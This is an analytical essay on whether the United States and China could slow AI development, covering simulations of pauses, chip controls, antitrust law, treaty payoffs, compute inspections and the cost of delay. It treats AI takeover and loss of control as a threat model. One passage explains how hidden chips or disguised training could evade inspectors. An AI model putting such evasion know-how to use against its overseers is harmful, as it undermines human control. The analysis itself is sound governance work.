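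The 29% also depends on what happens after the leader finishes. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that the first country to build AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything ends the danger in both countries, for example by using that AI to stop or defend against the other country's. This is a strong assumption, because the other country might see such an intervention as an act of war, or might have hidden its programme well enough to carry on.

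If the follower instead keeps developing its AI after the leader finishes, a pause by the leader makes the follower's later models safer only if the follower also gets the safety research. Publishing that research would help, even though it would give the country that paid for it no advantage over its rival.

Some domestic rules make the leader safer but raise the overall risk to the world. Gan finds that two of the four rules in the AI Futures Project's plan do this: the monthly cap on risk and the requirement to use only older models for AI research. Both slow the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff period. The follower can then catch up when models are capable enough to be dangerous, and it has done less safety research. The same delay at the beginning would only give it time to reach a fairly weak model. Fixed compute shares avoid this problem by spreading the delay over the whole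 period.

This result is awkward for the AI Futures Project, which considers a well-run cap on risk the best of its four rules for the United States. The group proposes adjusting the cap as China speeds up or slows down. But if the government had to relax the cap whenever China came close, it would be allowing more risk at the most dangerous stage.

### Would slowing American companies slow Chinese ones?

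In response to the fear of losing to China, the AI Futures Project argues that part of an American slowdown would spread to China even without an agreement. If American companies build less capable models, Chinese companies have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal, so they take longer to catch up. By the same reasoning, an American company that speeds up to stay ahead also speeds up its Chinese rivals.

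The group also argues that American companies can't yet stop a major state's intelligence service from stealing their models, so a race might give China superhuman AI shortly after the United States builds it. If American companies slowed down and spent the time on security, they might end up with a larger lead at the level of capability that matters most. This is plausible if security improves quickly. Otherwise, the slowdown narrows the lead and the finished model is still easy to steal.

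China might also follow the American example because its government wants safe development too. If it didn't, the United States could speed up again once Chinese dominance looked close. American officials would then need to know how capable the best Chinese models are, including unreleased ones. They would also need to decide well before the 12 months ran out, because researchers and chips moved to other work would take time to return.

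### Chip controls

A leader can also make room for a slowdown by limiting the follower's compute. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei responds to worries about China by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain it and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei asks Congress to pass the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which would tighten controls on AI chips and related technology.

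*Agreements Have a Clock* estimates that a follower six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much compute as the leader. On these numbers, if the United States lost its advantage in chips, it could hardly pause alone without losing its lead.

Further cuts to the follower's compute bring smaller gains. In the simplified example above, halving the follower's own research would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to about 16.5. But if quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, as Gan assumes, controls would have to remove three quarters of the follower's compute to halve its research. Halving what the follower copies from the leader would add as much time, and doing both would extend the catch-up time to about 24 months. Better security and limits on distillation may therefore be as valuable as chip controls.

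There is little evidence about the actual effect of export controls. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the AI Futures Project still puts the American lead at only four to eight months. The lead might have been smaller without the controls, but they clearly haven't left China years behind. One reason is that Chinese companies could use restricted chips in overseas data centres. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences for chips used this way when the data centre supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies.

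The rule is only weeks old, so nobody can yet measure how much closing that route widens the lead. Even if losing the access doubled the time a Chinese company needed between major releases, the company wouldn't necessarily fall behind twice as fast, because it could still learn from American models in the meantime.

### How could a government compel a slowdown?

A law would remove much of the disadvantage an American company faces when it slows down and its American competitors don't. Anthropic loses time relative to OpenAI by voluntarily waiting 14 days, whereas a wait that applied to both would leave their relative positions roughly unchanged. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require companies to slow down today with very little preparation, although some of its proposals may need an act of Congress. Auditors with the same access as employees would check compliance.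 If penalties were harsh enough, protecting and interviewing whistleblowers might be sufficient to check how companies use their compute.

Amodei proposes five principles for such a law:

1. Companies must assess the risks of their models.
2. They must test those models and let outsiders audit them.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company, with access like an employee's.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
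5. Government and industry control the pace of the frontier as a whole.

The first three would mainly help the government find out what companies are building, and the last two would slow those companies down. Evaluators have made the most progress so far. Anthropic has begun working with them, and the White House accord in September encouraged other companies to take similar steps.

Lifland expects the speed limit, Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, to delay American companies by up to five months. If China would need a year to catch up with a United States that had halted, the companies could accept that delay and stay ahead.

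But the wait works much like the rule about older models, with a delay of two or three months instead of nine. It would have the most effect late in the takeoff period, when AI does most of the research, a pattern that raised global risk in Gan's simulations. Gan did not simulate a wait this short, and it might be too short for the follower to catch up. A government worried about this could combine the wait with a limit, from the start, on the compute used for capability research.

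Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and would keep companies liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they obeyed the federal rules. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Liability gives a company a reason to slow down without anyone telling it how long to wait. But it works poorly for the worst outcomes, because nobody can collect damages after an irreversible loss of control.

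### Could the companies agree among themselves?

Because Congress may not act in time, others have proposed that AI companies coordinate among themselves. In their joint statement on frontier AI, the state legislators who called the rogue agents a warning shot also asked for an industry pact with verification. According to Siddiqui, Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though agreement could be difficult. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman thinks putting more emphasis on safety would have drawbacks but be worth it to maintain confidence in American companies.

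By 30 November OpenAI was proposing common rules. Its *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to an article on the proposal, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each of a series of capability thresholds. One way to tell when a model reaches a threshold would be perplexity, which measures how well it predicts text. OpenAI argues that a company holding back alone can fall behind competitors, and says its own pause hurt it competitively. It has not specified the first threshold or how a company would pass the check, so developers do not yet have a rule to accept or refuse.

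Verification matters because each company would gain from cheating while the others waited. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies could voluntarily accept a limit on risk, measured by assessors they all trusted. They could then slow down in small steps, with each company continuing to slow only while the others did. The Project calls this arrangement very fragile, since any frontier company could leave and restart the race.

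American competition law is another obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by competitors to delay their products can look like such an agreement. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment, and they settled without a trial. Good intentions aren't a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

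Antitrust law doesn't make every safety pact illegal. Agreeing to share test results or use the same auditors would be less legally risky than agreeing on when to train or release a model. Companies could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object, but its answer would not stop a customer from suing them. Congress could exempt safety pacts from antitrust law, or make them unnecessary by requiring each company to wait.

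A president could help without new legislation. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the government powers over industry for national defence, lets companies make voluntary agreements under official supervision and protects them from antitrust suits over actions they take to carry out those agreements. The government used the Act in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the Covid pandemic. The president would first have to find that there is a threat to national defence or preparedness. That finding might be easier to justify for AI agents that break into computer systems than for the more speculative danger of superintelligence.

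## Could rivals agree to slow down and check each other?

Congress can make American companies slow down together, but it has no authority over Chinese ones. To slow down for much more than a year, the United States would need China to slow down too, and each government would want proof that the other was doing so.

### How fear of catastrophe changes the race

Whether such an agreement could last depends partly on how dangerous the two governments think a race would be. The table below gives invented payoffs for country A, and country B faces the same choices. A catastrophe that leaves both with nothing is possible if either country races, but not if both slow down.

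| What the countries do | Payoff to A without a catastrophe | Average payoff if racing carries a 10% risk | Average payoff if racing carries a 60% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A races, B slows down | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Both race | 4 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| A slows down, B races | 2 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

At a 10% risk, A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 9 instead of 6 if B slows down, and 3.6 instead of 1.8 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 3.6, although each would get 6 if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise alone would do little to change the outcome, because each side gains by breaking it.

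At a 60% risk, racing against a country that slows down is worth only 4, so neither side has a reason to break a mutual slowdown. But if A expects B to race, A still does better by racing. Mutual slowdown and mutual racing are both stable, and the countries end up in whichever one they expect. A should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 29% chance that B will.

With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma ends at a risk of 40%, where racing against a restrained rival has an expected payoff of 10 × 0.6, or 6. Just above that point, each country still needs a lot of confidence that the other will slow down. At a 45% risk, A should slow down only if it is at least 69% sure that B will too.

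Both governments have to see the danger before they will agree to slow down. If government A puts the risk at 10% and government B puts it at 60%, A will race, and B will race because it expects A to. Test results that both sides believe could therefore help an agreement as much as inspections do. But a government that trusts its own AI and fears only its rival's has a reason to race harder.

### Why cheating gets harder to answer

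*Agreements Have a Clock* adds inspections to the prisoner's dilemma. Its payoffs are also invented. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other never responds, 1.0 in an open race, and 0.6 if it keeps waiting while the other advances. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If inspectors find a secret programme in time, the other country restarts its own, and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.
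2. Cheating stops paying once the chance of discovery reaches about 32%, because 3.2 − 0.32 × 2.2 is about 2.5.
3. For a cheating follower, discovery comes in time if it comes before the follower overtakes the paused leader. At the start of the pause that takes 12 months. Even inspectors who needed 31 months on average to find a secret programme would have a 32% chance of finding it within 12.
4. Compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two, although neither country's AI has improved.
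5. Inspectors with less time have to look harder, which costs more. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it won't pay more than that. The cost reaches this limit when the catch-up time is 6.9 months, at month 18.9 of the pause.

An agreement can therefore collapse even though both countries have kept to it and the gap between them hasn't changed. A treaty that gave inspectors ten months to find cheating would work at the start but be too lenient a year later. Negotiators could write in a deadline that shortens over time, or schedule an earlier restart.

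Gan also calculates how long cooperation would last under other assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors check it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A country needs two months to restart after finding cheating | 10.9 |
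| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| The leader expects to win 55% of the control over AI in a race, instead of half | 10.8 |

In the model, matched safety research makes a mutual pause about a third less risky, so both countries have more to lose by ending it and are willing to pay more for inspections. Halving the cost of monitoring protects the agreement for nearly all of the planned 36 months. After month 31.8, a cheater would no longer have time to overtake the leader before the scheduled restart.

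The last two rows are awkward for American policy. Chip controls that keep China behind give the United States more time to respond to cheating, which makes an agreement easier to sustain. But if China expects to do worse in a race, it also expects a smaller share of control under the agreement, so it has more to gain from a secret programme that succeeds.

Stopping compute from growing would also gain time. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post, proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. It argues that recursive self-improvement depends on huge additions of capacity. In the model, the catch-up time falls because compute grows, so the limit would remove that cause, although better algorithms could still shorten the time.

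A mutual pause of 24 months would lower the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world to 6.7%, compared with 80% if both countries race. But cooperation in the original example can last only 18.9 months, so the countries would need matched safety research or cheaper monitoring to sustain a 24-month pause. The 6.7% figure again assumes that the first country to finish the takeoff period ends the danger from the other. If the follower carries on instead, the chance is 79%, because it still builds the most dangerous models.

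Even under inspections that make cheating unprofitable, a follower that cheated would have a 68% chance of overtaking the leader before anyone found out. Cutting that chance to 10% would require inspections about six times as intensive, at more than three times the price either country would pay. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium under inspection, because a country that is sure its rival will cheat does best by cheating too.

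Gan also assumes that a country loses its strategic position once a rival passes it. A follower that cheated from the first day of a 36-month pause would overtake the waiting leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still finish the takeoff period first. The temptation to cheat is therefore strong only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, such as for attacking the other side's computer networks. Otherwise, an agreement could last beyond these dates.

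### Two draft agreements

The treaty that Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted in November 2025 would stop AI development well short of superintelligence. Its limits on training runs are set in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run takes. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limit is below what companies had already used to train a model. People could keep using existing models.

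Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. At the same speed, 10,000 H100s would pass the upper threshold in just over a day.

Better algorithms would let developers build more capable models within the same limit, so the draft also restricts research that leads towards superintelligence or would make compliance harder to check. The United States and China would lead a council that could adjust the rules. Other countries that refused to join would face export controls on chips, sanctions and visa bans, and the coalition could disrupt a dangerous project as a last resort. Scher and colleagues want the agreement to cover the world because they expect that a deal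 between the United States and China alone would last only a couple of years before someone else caught up.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) would let AI advance much further before pausing it. In Gan's summary, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, continue development until AI matches top human experts in 2035, pause, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, all training takes place in audited clusters, and researchers work openly.

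Plan A gives safety researchers much more capable models to study and work with, and the public more of AI's benefits before the pause. It also means living for five years with AI that could do enormous damage. In Gan's work on a single company, a model at that level has a hazard of 2.82 a month if nobody has learned anything about safety. The plan therefore depends heavily on what researchers learn before 2035.

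A five-year pause is also nearly twice as long as the longest cooperation in Gan's example. The example's dates don't transfer directly, because its pause lasts three years and starts when AI can only just automate software engineering. But the same problem would arise if compute kept growing through the five years. Plan A would probably need to limit new chips, make inspections much cheaper, or both.

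MIRI's draft avoids the danger of living with expert-level AI, but governments would have to act sooner because it is meant to stop development before AI can automate AI research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't exist, and they propose building up to the full agreement in stages. If AI fully automates software engineering in 2027 or 2028, a treaty signed in 2029 would be too late for MIRI's draft but could still be in time for the plan that accepts expert-level AI.

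### What inspectors could count, and what they could miss

Both plans rely on counting AI chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them and few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police look for existing chips by combining sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, tips from whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Chips made after that would be easier to track.

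Continuations compares such checks with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check declared nuclear sites, account for nuclear material and investigate suspicions. Giant data centres may be easier to find than uranium enrichment plants, because satellites can see them and they use enormous amounts of power.

Smaller clusters of chips would be easier to hide. Suppose a country has five million H100s and inspectors lose track of 1% of them. Those 50,000 chips, with their servers and cooling, would need about 70 megawatts, which someone could hide at an existing industrial site. At half their maximum speed, the chips could complete a training run at MIRI's upper limit in under six hours, and one a thousand times larger in about eight months. Chips sold before the counting began would be the hardest to trace.

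Inspectors can check a declared data centre by sampling its chips at random. If a cheater uses 1% of the chips for a banned training run, checking 300 chips gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes making chips occasionally save a copy of the weights they are working on, which inspectors could compare with the training the owner declared.

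It is harder to tell what a chip is being used for. During reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks repeatedly, and this computation looks much like serving customers. A company could also use permitted inference to generate training data for a hidden project. Researchers can develop better algorithms with little computing power, so inspectors would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers to find banned research.

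Governments may not want foreign inspectors near their chips, because the same machines might hold military secrets or valuable models. Gan cites research by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Gan's monitoring cost doesn't include this security risk, so real governments might give up on inspections earlier than the example suggests.

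Some checks could start almost immediately, since counting chips and visiting buildings require no new technology. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access at first, while engineers develop tamper-resistant controls for the chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent methods. One relies on security features inside chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. They conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the technologies still have to be built or tested against attempts to defeat them.

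Simple rules are closer to being enforceable than precise ones. Inspectors could check a limit on new data centres, or confirm that a site had shut down, long before they could confirm that a Chinese company was spending exactly 5% of its compute on capability research.

### Threatening sabotage instead

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, proposed a different way to restrain rivals. They expect a state to sabotage any rival project that comes close to dominating AI. It could begin with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from racing to build superintelligence. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

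Deterrence of this kind doesn't require a treaty or trust. It might also solve a problem in Gan's game, where the only punishment for cheating is to restart the race. When the takeoff model's risks replace the invented ones, a race from the start has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the follower knows the leader would rather keep waiting than join it. The threat to restart becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and cooperation then lasts from month 6.1 to month 10.4. A country that threatens to disable a data centre doesn't have to take the same risk with its own AI.

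A much lower risk doesn't help the agreement either. If full-speed development has a 25% chance of causing catastrophe instead of 75%, the leader would be willing to restart at once, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that they stop paying for inspections almost immediately.

It is hard to decide when to use sabotage. A missile launch is a clear event, but AI improves gradually inside buildings that the other side can't enter. If each year brought a 5% chance that one side wrongly concluded its rival was about to win, the chance of at least one such mistake in a decade would be about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Some of those mistakes could lead to attacks between nuclear powers. Companies could also spread training across many sites or move it underground to make sabotage harder.

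Sabotage works better as a way to enforce an agreement than as a substitute for one, and MIRI's draft keeps it in reserve for that purpose. Inspections would give each side better information about what the other was building, and an agreed limit would define what counts as a violation.

### Diplomacy in 2026

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI's dangers, but not to slow down. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Less than a week later, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to create one. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the Chinese account, also mentions a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a round due in November. The White House announced the same terms. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *China and the US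 agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) saw these steps as incremental.

Bessent said in November that the two sides would also exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could bring their estimates of the danger closer together, which matters if neither will give up a race until both fear it. The incident channel could do the same, but only if governments will report embarrassing failures to a rival. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

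Rivals can set up a hotline long before they agree to limit their weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union set theirs up in 1963 and signed their first agreement to limit nuclear missiles nine years later. A similar delay would be far too long if AI automates its own research before 2030.

Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has said that AI must develop under human control (Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit*, 2026). When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi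 agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement does not limit how capable AI becomes.

China's position has been fairly consistent. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 already said that AI should remain under human control, and objected to countries using technological monopolies and coercive measures to obstruct others' AI. But these statements are weak evidence that China would accept a pause. A country that is behind loses nothing by calling for coordination, and would gain if the leader slowed down. An offer from China to let foreign inspectors count its chips would be much better evidence.

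The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, doesn't involve China. Basu lists its signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page text calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal obligations (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Evaluators who work inside American companies might eventually help reassure China, if Chinese companies admitted evaluators too and each side trusted the other's.

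Britain wants a wider agreement. On 30 November, in the government's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham urged countries to accept that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate a Manchester Compact. According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), the compact would call for people to be able to intervene in AI systems, for companies or governments to report incidents, and for independent safety checks.

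Those terms would make it easier to tell when a slowdown was necessary, but they don't include one. Britain's AI Security Institute says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. The G20 works by consensus, so American opposition to global rules could leave the compact with very general wording.

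In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development, so that alignment research and society could keep up. The Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* describes two requirements. Leading developers would need to be able to verify that rivals around the world had stopped or slowed, and a bad actor must not be able to use the slowdown to get ahead in secret. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should set the rules.

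Neither of Anthropic's conditions is close to being met. No company can send inspectors into a Chinese data centre, so governments would have to arrange most of the verification. Amodei wants the United States to try to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

Those two aims may be hard to combine. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials kept chip controls out of the alert proposal. The two countries were still arguing about those controls in Shenzhen, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). A hotline can work without settling that dispute, but an agreement that limits compute would have to specify how many chips each country may have. China is unlikely to sign one that permanently fixes its share well below America's.

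## What would delay cost, and who should decide?

Even a slowdown that every country observed would have drawbacks. If advanced AI can cure diseases, some people will die waiting for it. Living standards will also rise later than they could have. And if only democratic countries slow down, an authoritarian state may build the most powerful AI first.

Matthew Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, compares pausing AI now to pausing electricity in 1880. In simple growth models, AI able to replace human workers makes the economy grow at least ten times as fast. Barnett therefore expects AI to produce nearly all growth eventually, so stopping it would be like stopping technology in general. A pause would cost less at first, because companies could keep finding uses for existing models. One reader replied that growth would still exceed 5% a year if AI stopped getting smarter in 2027, largely because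 of robots. Barnett doubted this because a limit on chips would also slow the training of robots.

### A break-even calculation

Bostrom puts deaths worldwide at 170,000 a day. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the 8.2 billion people alive. Suppose that advanced AI will either kill everyone or immediately end almost all deaths. If it is delayed by a year, 0.75% of people will die in the meantime, so the delay saves lives on balance if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

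The exact figure is a little lower, because an AI launched today might have killed some of the people who die during the delay. If that AI had a 20% chance of killing everyone, 80% of people would survive on average. After a year's delay, only 99.25% of today's population would still be alive, so the chance of disaster would have to fall by 0.6 percentage points, to 19.4%, for the same number to survive.

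Delay passes this test even on a low estimate of what safety research achieves. In the 2022 estimate that starts from a 50% risk, each year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one percentage point, more than the 0.4 points needed to break even at that level of risk. But that estimate covers every kind of existential catastrophe, including some that might leave people alive. If only half of these catastrophes killed everyone, a year's delay would roughly break even.

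The case for a delay depends on how much it would lower the risk. If a year's work could halve a 2% risk, that would be a good reason to wait, whereas even a 10% risk would be no reason to wait if nobody could reduce it.

### How the assumptions change the answer

Cures would probably arrive gradually, because new treatments need clinical trials and hospitals need time to adopt them. Suppose the death rate falls steadily to zero over the 20 years after advanced AI arrives. A year's delay then raises the death rate in each of those years by a twentieth of 0.75%, which still adds up to 0.75%. The delay causes about as many extra deaths as it would if the cures arrived all at once, but spread over a longer period.

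A pause does less harm if it delays cures by less than its own length. Researchers could keep using existing AI tools during a pause, and some trials would take just as long either way. If a year's pause delayed cures by three months, the break-even would be 0.19 points.

Counting years of life instead of lives gives less weight to people who are already old. If cures would give the people who die during the delay another 15 years each, and the average person alive would have 50 years left, the break-even is 0.75 × 15/50, or about 0.23 points. But if AI could also reverse ageing, an 80-year-old would have as many years to lose as a child, and the break-even would go back up to about 0.7.

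Counting future generations changes the answer far more. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that every second of delay in settling our part of the universe loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. He still concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

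| Assumption | Fall in the chance of everyone dying that would justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI ends almost all deaths at once | 0.75 points |
| AI ends almost all deaths over 20 years | 0.75 points |
| AI prevents only half of deaths | 0.38 points |
| A year's pause delays cures by three months | 0.19 points |
| Years of life count, and ageing continues | 0.23 points |
| Years of life count, and AI reverses ageing | 0.7 points |
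| Future generations count fully | 0.0000001 points |

All these figures would be higher if delay gave authoritarian states an advantage. If a year's delay made it five percentage points more likely that such a state would lead in AI, and someone considered that a tenth as bad as everyone dying, the break-even would rise by half a point, almost as much as the deaths from disease add. The first few months of an American slowdown would probably add much less, because China would need about a year to catch up.

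### Is it best to wait only briefly?

In 2026 Bostrom returned to the question and asked what would be best for people already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because people will still die of age and disease without it. In the simplest version of the calculation, he assumes that the average person has 40 years left and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 years by cutting everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Building it at once then lengthens the average life unless the chance of everyone dying is above 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If superintelligence gave people only 60 more years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33%.

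These limits apply to a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. To work out when to build it, Bostrom assumes that safety research cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year. It is then best to launch when waiting another year would lose as much life to ordinary deaths as the extra research would save. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about eight months.

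That result depends on a death rate that is much too high for a short wait. Bostrom gets 2.5% a year by dividing one by 40 years, but 170,000 deaths a day is only 0.75% a year. Most people die when they are old, so few of those alive today will die in the next few years. Putting 0.75% into the same formula lengthens the best wait from eight months to about 11 years. The true answer would be somewhat less than 11 years, because the death rate would rise as the people waiting got older.

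Medical progress would also lengthen the optimal delay. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. It might then make sense to wait 50 years, because most people alive now could still expect to be alive when the delay ends. This supports proposals to ban superintelligence while allowing narrower AI tools for medical research.

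In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, worries about dying in an AI catastrophe before he reaches 65. Bostrom's argument counts only existing people. In a discussion of his paper, Bostrom himself wrote that he would not defend this as the correct moral view, or as the one he would endorse all things considered.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

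*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) considers AI that would raise annual consumption growth from 2% to 10% but carries a one-off chance of killing everyone. The highest chance worth accepting depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists measure with γ (gamma). When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount to their wellbeing. When γ is 2, the benefit levels off, and even infinite consumption would make life only about a sixth better than an average American life today.

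| Value of γ | Highest acceptable risk if AI only speeds up growth | Highest acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make such a difference because extra years don't lose value the way extra wealth does. Someone who already lives comfortably may gain little from a second house but a lot from another century of life.

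Like Bostrom's 97%, these limits compare using AI with never using it. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while research makes AI safer, but leaves this option out of the model. With Jones's numbers, losing one year of faster growth is about as bad as an extra 0.7 points of extinction risk when γ is 1, and 0.2 points when γ is 2. A one-year delay that lowered the risk by one point would be worth the lost growth in both cases. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model, and a 2025 correction to the code shows that a pause is best under some assumptions.

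People who accept the same estimates could still disagree about when to build advanced AI. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, since they have less to lose and can't wait for better odds. Jones finds that people on low incomes should be more willing to gamble on faster growth. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. An ageing chief executive may therefore have good personal reasons to move faster than the public would want.

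### Would it matter if AIs replaced people?

The argument in *Astronomical Waste* works best for disasters such as an asteroid strike, which would leave nobody to enjoy the future. Barnett points out that AIs could build a civilisation of their own after taking over. If the AIs' lives were worth as much as human lives, the distant future would be no less valuable. Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay depends on valuing the human species above its successors. Without that preference, the case depends on the interests of people alive today, and Barnett thinks they have good reason to want AI sooner if they put the risk of extinction below about 15%.

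That last step uses the wrong test, because people alive today could still gain from a delay if it lowered a 15% risk by more than 0.75 percentage points. The point about AI successors is harder to answer. Critics reply that AIs might not be conscious, or might fill the universe with things people would not value. Barnett answers that nobody knows whether either is true, and that an AI civilisation could just as easily be better than a human one.

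But the conclusion depends on AI successors being worth very nearly as much as people. On Bostrom's 2003 figures, avoiding one percentage point of takeover risk would justify a delay of 100,000 years even if an AI civilisation were worth 99% as much as a human one. Someone undecided also has a reason to wait, because people can hand the future to AIs later if they learn that this would be good, but they probably couldn't take it back.

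In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding doubts that people whose main aim is to prevent extreme suffering should clearly prefer human-controlled AI to uncontrolled AI. Vinding cites Brian Tomasik, a writer on reducing suffering, who sees only a 52% chance that human control would lead to less suffering. Vinding doesn't oppose campaigning for a pause but thinks its advocates are often overconfident.

Barnett also denies that AI is the first technology to threaten the world as people know it. The spread of farming destroyed entire hunter-gatherer cultures, and to their members that was the end of the world. Barnett is glad that farming spread anyway. But the benefits went to the farmers' descendants, not to the people who lost their land or their lives. In this comparison, people alive today are in the position of the hunter-gatherers, so they have a strong reason to want a say in what happens.

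### Would pacing protect the leading companies?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules to serve itself. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on the same day, and that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also suggests the companies may want rules that keep out new competitors.

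Fixed costs could have this effect. If audits and evaluators cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with a budget of $10 billion would spend 0.5% of it on them, but a start-up with $100 million would spend half its money. A rule that applied only to frontier developers would spare the start-up until it tried to become one.

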